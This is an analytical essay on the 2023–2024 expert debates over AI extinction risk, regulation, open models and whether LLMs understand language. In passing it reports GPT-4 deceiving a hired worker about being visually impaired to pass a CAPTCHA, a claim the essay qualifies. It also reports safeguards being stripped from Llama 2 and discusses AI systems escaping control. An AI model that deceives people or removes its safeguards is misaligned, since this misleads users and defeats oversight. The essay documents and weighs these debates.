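Unlike LeCun, Mitchell thought superhuman AI was too speculative to plan for. People had wrongly predicted it since the 1950s and 1960s, and she saw no evidence that the current predictions were right. She also thought that human intelligence is specialised for human bodies, needs and societies, and that models that learn passively from text miss much of what people know about the world.

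She also thought journalists exaggerated what current AI could do. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be visually impaired. Mitchell investigated and found that a person had suggested using a worker and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 had no access to the web. Her correction is good evidence that the reports overstated GPT-4's independence, though we can infer little from it about what more capable systems would do.

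In his best reply, Bengio told Griffiths that he didn't know when superhuman AI would arrive, but that "whether it's three years or 30 years" people needed to start preparing, since decades of warnings had produced little action on climate change. Mitchell can answer that nobody can prepare usefully for a machine whose design is unknown, which would be an argument against particular preparations but wouldn't show that the threat is unreal.

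Mitchell also attacked the idea of a machine that is smarter than people in every respect but misunderstands what they ask for. She argued that a truly intelligent system would realise that someone who asks it to fix climate change does not want it to kill everyone. She is right that such a system would understand the request, but it would also need a motive to act on what people want. Russell's coffee robot could know that the human wants to live and still get no reward for keeping them alive. The other side came close to making this point when it argued that a cleverer Hitler would have done more harm.

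Bengio argued that brains are machines, so nothing in principle prevents people from building better ones. He thought current systems were good at intuition but still lacked deliberate reasoning, and that closing the gap could take from a few years to decades. He also now made the instrumental convergence argument, which he had watched Russell and LeCun debate in 2019. In his own interview, LeCun still described Bengio as more worried about immediate threats than about a machine taking over.

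LeCun compared the risk from AI to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, put Tegmark's own estimate of the AI risk above 10%. If LeCun and Tegmark had the same period in mind, their estimates differed by a factor of at least ten million. Von Wendt at first listed Bengio's estimate as 10% to 50%, but Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that this was the probability of superhuman AI and that he got it from a show of hands at a workshop.

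### The dispute over malicious users

The speakers disagreed most directly about people who would deliberately use AI to do harm. Bengio thought it "almost certain" that somebody would misuse smarter-than-human AI once it was widely available. Tegmark compared such people to mass shooters, who already try to kill as many people as they can.

LeCun replied that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they would have the more powerful AI. This was a broader version of his 2016 joke about an AI built to destroy a malevolent one. As evidence, he cited social media companies, which rely on AI to take down hate speech and terrorist propaganda. He accepted that attackers sometimes have the advantage, but saw no reason to think they always would with AI.

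A moderation system does well if it misses only one post in a hundred, but defenders would have to stop every attack that could kill everyone. If they stop 99% of such attacks and 100 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. LeCun's evidence about moderation therefore doesn't carry over to attacks that could wipe out humanity, although it is relevant to lesser ones. He also wanted powerful models to be open, which would give attackers the same models as everyone else, so defenders would have to rely on their greater numbers and resources.

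Mitchell gave a better answer when she spoke to Griffiths. She said that malicious use was the only plausible route to catastrophe, but asked whether AI adds anything unique. She argued that terrorists can already find instructions for weapons online, and would still have to get past the many layers of institutions and technology that protect a society. This is a strong argument about the AI of 2023, but Bengio and Tegmark were talking about machines that could do the research themselves. Mitchell's reply again depends on her belief that such machines are a long way off.

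### The vote

At the start, 67% of voters supported the motion and 33% opposed it, while 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The voting app failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, suggested treating the result as a draw for now, and promised to email ticket-holders a ballot.

Several results then circulated. The recording briefly shows 61% to 39%, which von Wendt first took as the outcome, and Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a 4% gain for the sceptics. The organisers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives a three-point swing to the sceptics. A commenter on von Wendt's post copied the organisers' final tally of 64% to 36%, which the organisers had called a 4% gain, probably because of rounding. The sceptics therefore won by the rules of the series, although almost two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with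 them.

A shift this small could easily have occurred without the sceptics being more persuasive. If 9% of each side had changed their minds, the larger side would have lost six points and gained three, which matches the final result. The shift could even have occurred without anyone changing their mind. If half of the motion's opponents returned the emailed ballot but only 44% of its supporters did, the count would also be about 64% to 36%. Nobody has published how many people replied.

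The opening vote is more informative, because it shows that most of an audience willing to pay for an evening on AI already accepted the motion. These people were probably more interested in AI than most Canadians, so the vote is a poor guide to public opinion. It is also unclear what they thought the motion meant, since Griffiths only read out a definition of existential risk after the rebuttals. Some may have changed their minds about the meaning of the question rather than about AI. A vote by people without technical training also cannot settle whether the risk is real.

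Von Wendt suspected that Mitchell's flat dismissal had made LeCun look moderate and reasonable by comparison. That is possible, but the vote cannot confirm it because voters were not asked for their reasons.

### How the two sides talked past each other

Five days after the debate, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, posted an analysis of why the speakers had so often missed each other's points. He found five causes of confusion:

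- **Whether to count future safety work.** LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem. Bengio and Tegmark said people had to recognise the risk in order to solve it. Byrnes compared this to fires, which rarely destroy cities today because fire departments take the danger seriously. He thought it a minor source of confusion.
- **Dates and LLMs.** The speakers argued about when dangerous AI might arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. If astronomers saw a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, Byrnes noted, everyone would call it an existential threat.
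- **Arguments that work by association.** Both sides chose arguments partly for the impression they left about who was sensible and who was not.
- **Policy.** All four speakers and Griffiths drifted from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. Byrnes himself thought the risk very serious but was weakly against a ban on large training runs.
- **Priorities.** Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Byrnes objected that by this logic every problem distracts from every other, and that the argument assumes the motion is false instead of showing it.

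Griffiths's interviews give a rough indication of which of these confusions came from the debate format. He spoke with each debater alone, without an opponent or a time limit. LeCun still said that people would solve the problem or not build the machine. Mitchell still warned that talk of extinction could deprive people of the benefits of AI, and Tegmark still moved from the risk to his proposed pause. The comparison is imperfect because all four were rehearsing for that evening and Griffiths chose the questions, but it suggests that the format did not create most of the confusion.

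The debate format had much influence only on the arguments by association. Speakers had six minutes and needed votes, so Mitchell had good reason to compare her opponents' fears to fears of vaccines, and Bengio had good reason to bring up oil companies. But the format only partly explains these arguments, since Tegmark had already likened the sceptics to the characters of the film *Don't Look Up* in his interview.

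The confusion about future safety work and about policy came mainly from a vague motion. "Poses an existential threat" can mean that AI is dangerous if people do nothing, or that it will remain dangerous even after they do their best. Tegmark said his side was "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk negligible, and both claims can be true. *Munk Debate on AI* proposes a motion on slowing AI research or on releasing the most advanced models openly, either of which would have made policy the subject of the debate instead of a digression.

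The other two, about dates and priorities, reflect the actual disagreement. Mitchell thought dangerous AI was so far off that planning for it wasted attention, and rewording the motion would not have changed her mind. Byrnes replied that nobody should be 99% sure that a technology is more than 30 years away, since deep learning had been an obscure part of AI 30 years earlier. He disagreed with LeCun over a different question. LeCun believed he knew in outline how to build an obedient human-level AI, but Byrnes had studied the design and thought it would produce machines that pursued their own interests. That question is technical enough for the two men to make progress on it, but it would have been hard to settle in front of a lay audience.

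The longer format improved the tone and made the positions clearer. Von Wendt counted himself among the 8% who did not expect to change their minds, and he still thought LeCun was wrong, but his impression of LeCun improved as he watched. One of his commenters, who had sided with the sceptics, moved towards Bengio's position. These are only two viewers' reactions, and none of the four speakers changed position on stage.

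### Ng's conversations with Hinton and Bengio

On 5 June, Ng said in a video on Twitter that he did not share his peers' concerns about extinction, as Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'* reported. But he said he respected many of the people who had signed the statement and wanted to be sure he understood them. He asked his followers whom he should talk to and promised to report back.

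He then recorded conversations with Bengio and Hinton and posted short summaries. He and Bengio agreed that a good next step would be to describe concrete scenarios in which AI could do significant harm. He and Hinton agreed, as Analytics India Magazine also reported, that AI researchers needed a rough consensus on the risks, like the one climate scientists have on climate change. They also agreed that AI models understand the world to some extent, and thought that shared answers to such technical questions would help researchers reach that consensus.

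The Toronto debate badly lacked concrete scenarios. Some viewers who shared Bengio's and Tegmark's worries complained that neither had explained, step by step, how AI would kill people. One reason to withhold a scenario is that critics can pick at its details while ignoring the many others. But Ng had asked how AI could cause extinction, and a general argument about intelligence and power was unlikely to satisfy him.

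The comparison with climate science was too hopeful. Climate scientists reached their consensus after decades of measuring temperatures and carbon dioxide on a planet that already existed. AI researchers in 2023 had no comparable measurements of how dangerous future systems would be, and LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about whether such systems were coming.

Ng and his two friends had agreed on how to continue the discussion, but his summaries gave no probability of extinction and no scenario that all three accepted. Ng still opposed a pause. By the end of October he was accusing large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open models, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Hinton had answered him in public.

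## October and early November 2023: accusations about motives

Ng and Hinton clashed in the week when governments made their first large announcements about advanced AI. On 30 October 2023, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. On 1 and 2 November, the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park for politicians, executives and researchers.

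Biden's order required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. By outside estimates, every model then on the market was below that threshold. But stricter rules looked possible, and researchers who opposed them began asking who would benefit from them. Much of the argument shifted from whether AI could kill everyone to the motives of the people who said it could.

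### From the "silent majority" to the summit

Earlier in October, LeCun called on what he called the silent majority of AI scientists and engineers to speak up. He meant those who do not believe in extinction scenarios, or who believe that people can make AI safe and that open platforms are the best way to do it. He gave no evidence that they were a majority. He also made doubt about extinction and support for open models sound like one cause, although a researcher can hold one view without the other.

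LeCun also posted the appeal on Facebook, where it drew more than 150 comments, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*. Bengio answered that nobody yet knew how to design safe, powerful AI systems, and he compared releasing such systems openly to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun replied that plenty of money was already going into making AI safe, and that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to do harm. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, defended the weapons comparison. Bengio agreed and added that restricting access to powerful systems would reduce the harm even if it could not eliminate the risk.

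In an interview with the Financial Times that month, LeCun questioned the motives behind calls for AI regulation. He warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, here by keeping out competitors. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he blamed the calls on a "superiority complex" among leading companies and described their claim that only they were trustworthy enough to develop AI as "incredibly arrogant".

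Meanwhile, Hinton and Bengio were asking for rules. In the last full week of October they joined 22 other academics and experts in a policy paper. According to VentureBeat, the paper urged companies and governments to devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety. DailyAI quoted Hinton as saying that companies planned, within 18 months, to train models with 100 times more computation than the current best, and that there was "essentially no regulation" of what they could do with them. In an article for Canada's Globe and Mail, Bengio wrote that his apprehension had grown steadily as LLMs improved over the past year, and that the risks kept him up at night, especially when he thought about his grandson.

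On Sunday 29 October, Tegmark asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for realising that nobody could refute the case for extinction risk "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". He listed Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but also Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, among the people who had made that case.

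LeCun, who worked for Meta, answered the remark about lobbying by saying that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. He told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. In the same post, quoted in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, he wrote that if these campaigns succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, and that he expected Tegmark to agree this would be a catastrophe.

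At about the same time, the Australian Financial Review published an interview with Ng, who had taught Altman at Stanford. Ng said two bad ideas, that AI could make humanity extinct and that governments should respond with burdensome licences, had together produced the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring a licence to develop AI. He said he supported "thoughtful regulation", but that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction".

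Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) summarised this as an accusation of lying, and so did others. Ng's quoted words are a little milder, because a company can spread a fear that it shares. His word "creating" does suggest, though, that the fear wasn't there before.

Hinton answered on 31 October that Ng was calling the idea of extinction a big-tech conspiracy. As evidence against a conspiracy, he wrote, "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to put AI research under lock and key and protect their business by banning open models. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) presents this as LeCun siding with Ng, but by writing "inadvertently" LeCun also conceded Hinton's point. He was no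 longer questioning his friends' motives and objected only to the consequences of what they said.

In a CNBC interview the same day, Hassabis said, "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," and denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He sorted the risks into near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by people with bad intentions, and the longer-term problem of keeping AGI under control. He wanted to start discussing the last problem early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". That is a reason someone might want regulation before the danger arrives, but it doesn't show whose interests the regulation would serve. DeepMind was advising the British government closely before the summit, so LeCun was right at least that the company had influence.

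On 2 November, the second day of the summit, Bengio told Business Insider (*The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI*, 2023) that LeCun was claiming there was no problem when "he doesn't know — nobody knows". He thought it was dangerous to make such claims without strong evidence. He also said that governments should listen to independent voices and not only to technology companies, and he called concentration of power "the number two problem" after extinction. LeCun had written on 29 October that concentration of power was what kept him up at night. The two agreed on more than their posts suggested, and disagreed mainly over which danger was greater.

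### Does a financial interest make a warning false?

LeCun, Ng and their supporters claimed that some companies would gain from strict rules, that the leaders of those companies did not believe their own warnings, and that the risk was therefore unreal. Readers could easily mistake these three claims for one.

Some companies would probably gain from regulation, because much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same whatever the size of the company. If a licence costs $2 million a year in lawyers and tests, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion and 40% for one with sales of $5 million. Large companies also had reason to fear open models. DailyAI quotes a leaked Google memo whose author thought open developers were doing with $100 what Google struggled to do with $10 million. The concern that rules favour large companies persisted. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain*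 noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open developers would find it much harder.

But how much a company gains depends on the rule. Elon Musk replied to Ng that the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars", not from a start-up in a garage, as SiliconANGLE reported. A rule limited to such clusters would burden the richest companies, not start-ups. Amodei gave a similar answer in August 2026, when he was again accused of regulatory capture. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones. He pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending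 on training.

These exemptions answer Ng's complaint about start-ups better than they answer LeCun's about open models. Meta could easily afford a licence. But if regulators stopped Meta from releasing its next free model, a small company that builds its product on those models would lose out, even if it needed no licence itself. Judging whether a proposal amounts to capture therefore requires checking both whom it exempts and whether it restricts the release of weights.

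The fact that a company would gain is weak evidence that its leaders are insincere. A vaccine manufacturer profits from fear of measles, but its scientists can still be afraid of the disease. Altman wrote in a February 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI months later, so he had no AI company to protect from competition when he wrote the post. A skeptic could answer that alarm about AI later helped OpenAI attract money and staff, but that is a different motive from the one LeCun attributed to him.

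LeCun did not really believe that technology leaders were insincere about the risk either. In response to Ng's interview, he had joked that "at least *one* Big Tech company" was releasing open models "and not lying about AI existential risk". He then wrote that lying was "a big word that I haven't used", which is hard to reconcile with the joke. He said that some technology leaders were genuinely worried, but that they exaggerated the risk, believed superhuman AI was just around the corner, and thought it was fine for them, but not the public, to build AI. In another post, he said he knew that Hassabis, at least, was sincere.

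This version of the charge is more plausible than a conspiracy. People find an argument more convincing when it suits them, and an executive who fears AI may sincerely conclude that his own company should be the one to build it. Companies can also exploit belief in extinction risk whether or not their executives share it. That week, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called this belief a "quasi-religious ideology" that big technology companies were using to promote their products.

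These accusations don't show that the risk is unreal. Even if Altman, Hassabis and Amodei believed nothing they said, Russell's argument about the coffee robot would be just as good, because it doesn't depend on their honesty. LeCun's complaints about "ammunition" and "inadvertently helping" don't show that the risk is unreal either. Helping lobbyists is a drawback of giving a warning, but people can reasonably accept it if the warning is true.

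Motives matter to people who cannot judge the arguments and have to rely on experts. Suppose a reader gives serious danger a 10% chance and thinks an honest expert is three times as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it is not. Hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate to 25%. If the reader then learns that this expert would have given the same warning either way, the estimate should return to 10%, not fall to zero. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that by discrediting the executives, LeCun and Ng could at most have removed whatever weight the executives' testimony had added.

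Hinton's resignation is hard to explain as lobbying for Google. His warnings are also hard to explain as an attempt to help the investment he still had in Cohere, whose chief executive dismissed talk of extinction. However, his resignation is evidence only that he was sincere, and he could still have been wrong. It is also weak evidence about the companies Ng was accusing, since Hinton no longer spoke for any of them.

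### LeCun's salary from Meta

LeCun's opponents used the same kind of argument against him. In April, Yudkowsky had brought up LeCun's job at Facebook, and Tegmark's remark about corporate lobbying was similar. After the Financial Times interview, the Gizmodo article *Meta's AI guy* described LeCun's message as a plea not to regulate Meta because its AI wasn't impressive enough.

Meta stood to gain if open models stayed legal. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggests that the company may have hoped to make its open models a kind of operating system for AI applications, as Google did with Android on smartphones. Meta could then sell other services while outside developers improved the shared standard. Accusing competitors of regulatory capture can also be a form of lobbying. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023), an Associated Press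 report, described technology leaders as disagreeing about the rules but all lobbying for ones that favoured them.

LeCun was not necessarily repeating his employer's line. The Decoder's article points out that he could have chosen another employer, and that he may have started Meta's open strategy himself. In that case the company's policy followed his opinion. His long record as a sceptic is weaker evidence of his independence than it looks, because he joined Facebook in 2013, according to his statement to the US Senate intelligence committee (LeCun, 2023). Even his half-joking post of 2016 came while the company was paying him.

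A better test of LeCun's motives came when he left Meta at the end of 2025. TechCentral.ie reported in 2026 that he was still arguing for open models and against blocking the spread of knowledge, which counts against the simplest accusation, that he held these views only because of his salary. It does not prove that Meta never influenced him, because people rarely give up a position they have defended in public for years, and he may have new interests in openness.

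Even if Meta had dictated every word one sceptic said, that would not have made AI more dangerous. Readers would only have had to discount his testimony, and then consider his arguments or listen to sceptics like Mitchell, who had no such employer.

### LeCun's case for open models

LeCun expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, so whoever controlled the assistants would control what he called people's "entire digital diet". If regulation killed open models, he thought, this control would go to a few companies on the West Coast of the United States and in China, with serious consequences for democracy and cultural diversity. He wanted people everywhere to contribute to AI platforms, as they do to Wikipedia, and thought they could do this only if the platforms were open.

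LeCun also thought openness made AI safer. Much of the internet runs on open-source software, and outside programmers who can read its code often find faults that its developers missed. He thought the same would be true of AI, and that people with good intentions could use open models to defend themselves against people with bad ones. In the Financial Times interview (copied on Today in the Markets), he said that people had also wanted to control the internet in its early days, and that it had flourished because it stayed open and decentralised.

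The comparison with software is limited in an important way, because a programmer can read source code line by line but nobody can read off the meaning of the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Releasing weights lets outside researchers run experiments that a company would not allow on its own servers, but they can't inspect the model for a hidden fault as they would an operating system.

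A company also cannot take back weights once people have copied them. In a letter to Meta quoted by IEEE Spectrum, two US senators argued that centralised models "can be more effectively updated and controlled to prevent and respond to abuse". When developers of ordinary open-source software publish a fix, users are glad to install it, but someone who wants a model for a harmful purpose has no reason to install a fix that would stop them.

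In a further objection from critics that week, the newsletter *AI 36 in the background* reported that people had cheaply removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2. A commenter asked why removing them cost so much less than installing them. The newsletter's author replied that good safeguards must be precise enough to make a model refuse dangerous requests and still answer harmless ones, while removing them takes no such precision. The author concluded that no company could make an open model safe against misuse, although Meta had tried.

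Defenders of open models answered that the dangerous information was already in published papers. The newsletter's author accepted that an expert could find it there, but argued that a model lets many more people do what only a few experts could do before. Better evidence could settle this dispute, but in 2023 neither side had good measurements of how much a model helped compared with a search engine, or of how many would-be attackers failed only because they lacked expertise.

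### Skynet and nuclear weapons

LeCun made the argument most briefly at the end of October. He said that many predictions of doom sounded like science fiction, and asked whether Skynet could have taken over if it had been open source. Skynet is the military AI in the *Terminator* films that turns on its makers and starts a nuclear war. LeCun apparently meant that outsiders would have noticed what was wrong with an open Skynet, or that other people would have had equally powerful machines to fight it.

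Hinton replied, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." He added that the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys, so everything should be fine. According to Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*, LeCun answered that "AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities", and that he didn't see how the analogy was relevant.

Hinton was mocking LeCun's argument in Toronto that good people would have the more powerful AI. Good people also have more nuclear weapons than terrorists do, but nobody concludes that terrorists should have some. LeCun's reply about what AI is designed for does not answer this, since airliners are designed to carry passengers and hijackers have still used them to destroy buildings.

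LeCun had better objections to the nuclear weapons analogy. Open AI models help millions of people, whereas spreading nuclear weapons has almost no benefit to offset the danger. More importantly, an AI that finds weaknesses in software can help the software's owners repair them before an attacker gets in, but a nuclear weapon protects a city from other nuclear weapons only by threatening revenge. LeCun had made this point about defence in other posts, and it is much stronger than the one he gave Hinton.

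How much open models help defenders depends on the threat. A company can send a software repair to its customers within hours, so in cybersecurity defenders may gain as much from open models as attackers do. Biology is less favourable, because a new disease can spread while doctors are still testing a vaccine. The worry about a system escaping human control is different, because nobody has to intend any harm. If the model is open, a careful laboratory cannot keep every copy contained, because anyone with a copy might give it more freedom.

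LeCun recognised how much his case depended on the size of the danger. He told TIME that the printing press had also helped people with bad intentions, and that society might want to live with such risks because the benefits were so large. But for people who believe the risks are existential, he said, "the trade-off is not a trade-off". He thought that belief was a big jump, and that current systems certainly posed no such risk. Bengio, by contrast, could accept that openness had spread knowledge and power and still want to restrict access to the most powerful systems, because he thought belief in existential risk might be justified within a few years.

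According to LeCun, Tegmark objected that extinction risk and open models were separate questions. They are separate in that a good case for openness is no evidence that AI is safe, but they are connected when a government decides what to allow, because the worst a model could do determines how much openness is worth. In public, people often treated them as a single question. *Civil war in the AI community* (2023), a blog's round-up of the week, divided the experts into pessimists who favoured closed platforms and optimists who favoured open ones. Musk fitted neither group, because he considered AI an existential threat and had attacked OpenAI for becoming closed.

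The posts contained little discussion of a compromise, which was to leave ordinary open models alone and restrict only those above some level of capability or computing power. LeCun objected that such limits go out of date. He gave the example of Sony's PlayStation 2, a games console that exceeded the export-control limit for powerful computers when it came out in 2000. That limit had aged badly, but a regulator could raise a limit as technology improves, and nobody can withdraw a model released by mistake.

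In July 2026, Google and OpenAI joined Meta and Microsoft in signing a letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in support of open weights, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Google and OpenAI had both released open models by then, so their interests may have changed. Still, their support for the letter counts against LeCun's prediction that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would use regulation to get rid of open models.

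### The photograph

In late October LeCun also posted a photo of himself with Hinton and Bengio, captioned as a reminder that "people can disagree about important things but still be good friends". Ng shared a photo of himself at a recent party for Hinton's retirement from Google.

The photographs suggest that the four men were on much better terms than their posts implied. Ng directed his accusation about extinction fears at companies, and LeCun was careful to call Hinton and Bengio mistaken, not dishonest. But LeCun chose the picture and wrote the caption, and it is unclear from VentureBeat's round-up of 31 October whether he posted it before or after the sharpest exchanges. That week, another user posted a mock diagnosis of the worried researchers, calling Hinton a "world-class eccentric" and Bengio a "hopelessly naive idealist". LeCun shared it and admitted that he had giggled.

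## Late November 2023 to 2024: machine understanding and regulation

Hinton and LeCun were arguing again by late November 2023. In a post quoted in Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*, Hinton wrote that LeCun thought the risk of an AI takeover was "miniscule" and so must give minuscule weight to "the opinions of many other equally qualified experts". LeCun replied that he just thought those experts' assumptions were wrong.

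Some arithmetic supports Hinton's complaint. By Tegmark's figure, LeCun's asteroid comparison in Toronto implied a risk of one in 100 million. If LeCun averaged this with the estimate of colleagues who put the AI risk at 10%, giving theirs a weight of only 1%, he would get about one in a thousand. Hinton would have to take LeCun's estimate into account too, but giving half the weight to an estimate near zero would only reduce 10% to 5%. Averaging favours the higher estimate, and LeCun could reasonably refuse to do it if he could show where his colleagues had gone wrong. So they had to argue about the assumptions behind their estimates, including whether LLMs understand what they say.

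Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has criticised neural networks for three decades, covered the argument in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* (2023). He identified the two main issues as whether deep learning understands anything and how governments should regulate AI.

### Whether LLMs understand what they say

Hinton argued that a machine can't predict text very well unless it has a model of what the text is about. Word statistics are enough to finish "once upon a", but to continue a story in which somebody leaves an ice cube on a hot stove, it helps to know what heat does to ice. Training reinforces whatever improves the network's predictions, so it favors the development of something that works like knowledge of heat.

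Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded OpenAI, made the same argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In a passage quoted by New Savanna (2024), he said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He also thought a good enough network could work out how a very wise person would behave, even if no such person existed. If he was right, a system that learned only from ordinary people's writing could still surpass them.

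In a talk in Toronto that October, Hinton had added that neural networks "don't pastiche together text" from the web, because they store weights rather than text. Marcus answered him in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, written about two months after the November exchange. He pointed out that weights can hold memorised text, and that the New York Times had shown in its lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT could reproduce long stretches of its articles. Marcus was right about this, but memorising some passages doesn't rule out understanding others, and people who can recite a poem often understand it too.

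Hinton also said that people make things up all the time, so an LLM's inventions don't prove that it lacks understanding. Marcus replied that people rarely invent things wholesale, whereas ChatGPT had written that he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. He suspected the error came from mixing him up with an illustrator named Gary who had worked on a book about a hen called Henrietta. The error is good evidence that LLMs fail differently from people, but weaker evidence that they understand nothing, since a system can model some subjects well and others badly.

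LeCun and Hinton discussed machine understanding directly on 25 November, politely by Marcus's account. Marcus thought LeCun was making the same argument that Marcus had made for years, that LLMs trained on huge amounts of text approximate well but understand only superficially. LeCun had posted that autumn that there is a continuum between reasoning and "approximate retrieval", with LLMs mostly at the retrieval end. In a February 2023 post, quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he had said a house cat had far more common sense than any LLM.

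LeCun gave a fuller version in March 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that intelligent beings can understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and that LLMs do these things only in a very primitive way or not at all. He estimated that an LLM trains on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 20 megabytes a second through the visual cortex, for a total of about 10^15 bytes, or 50 times as much as the LLM. He concluded that most of what people know comes from observing the world and never gets written down.

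Fridman objected that language is already compressed, and that people reveal a lot about physics even when they joke about somebody knocking over a cup. LeCun's own research gives this objection some support. He told Fridman that systems trained to predict every pixel of a video had failed, partly because details such as the texture of a carpet are unpredictable, and that his new design ignored them. If much of what reaches the eye is not worth predicting, counting bytes exaggerates the child's advantage.

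LeCun's argument about planning is stronger. Somebody travelling from New York to Paris breaks the trip into getting to the airport and catching a plane, then breaks those into smaller steps, down to standing up from a chair. LeCun accepted that an LLM could write the upper levels of this plan if it had seen similar plans in training. But he thought it would fail in unfamiliar situations and couldn't describe in words how to move the muscles. He also admitted that nobody knew how to train any AI system to learn all these levels.

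Ng sided with Hinton on machine understanding, as he had in their recorded conversation. In his letter *Does AI understand the world*, he discussed the Chinese Room, philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that following rules is not understanding. Ng gave the standard reply that the whole system might understand even if no part of it does, just as none of his neurons understands machine learning. Nando de Freitas of Google DeepMind also joined the November argument, "rather soberly" according to Marcus.

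Part of the disagreement was about what "understanding" means. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, had already surveyed a heated dispute among AI researchers over whether LLMs understand language "in any important sense". Marcus accepted that someone might credit LLMs with shallow understanding, and LeCun told Fridman that larger models "tend to really understand more about language". Neither claimed that LLMs understand nothing. It would have been more useful to ask which tasks an LLM should fail at if its understanding is shallow, because researchers can test that.

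### LeCun's argument that errors accumulate

LeCun also had a mathematical reason to doubt LLMs. An autoregressive model chooses each token based on the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated, so it builds on its own mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If errors are independent and an answer that goes wrong never recovers, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* = 0.01, this is about 37% for 100 tokens and under 1% for 500 tokens, or about a page of text.

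The result depends heavily on *e*:

| Error rate per token | Right after 100 tokens | Right after 500 tokens | Right after 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model write about ten times as much with the same reliability. So even if LeCun's assumptions hold, the formula sets no fixed limit on what LLMs can do. Long tasks need very low error rates, but engineers may be able to reach them.

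The assumptions are also doubtful. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". Suppose 1% of tokens are wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, fewer than 1% of 500-token answers contain no error. But if the errors all fall in the same 1% of answers, which are wrong from beginning to end, the other 99% are perfect. Real models are somewhere in between. A model that misreads a question will probably make many related errors, and models almost never get the second half of a long word wrong.

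Models can also correct themselves, which the formula rules out. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each token, but once off track has a 10% chance per token of noticing and recovering. In the long run it is on track about 91% of the time (0.10 divided by 0.11), however much it writes. If its chance of recovering is only 0.1% per token, the figure falls to about 9%. Researchers would have to measure how often models recover, because the formula doesn't give that rate. Recovery also helps only if the mistake can be undone. A model can correct a bad line of algebra but may not be able to restore a file it deleted.

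Fridman asked whether a model might return to correct answers after an error, since true statements are presumably common in its training data. LeCun didn't think so. He said developers could train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest were too varied to cover. Putting a random string of characters in a prompt, or swapping a few words into another language, could make a model produce nonsense. These examples show that LLMs can fail when a prompt is unusual, but not that errors accumulate from token to token, since the failure starts with the prompt.

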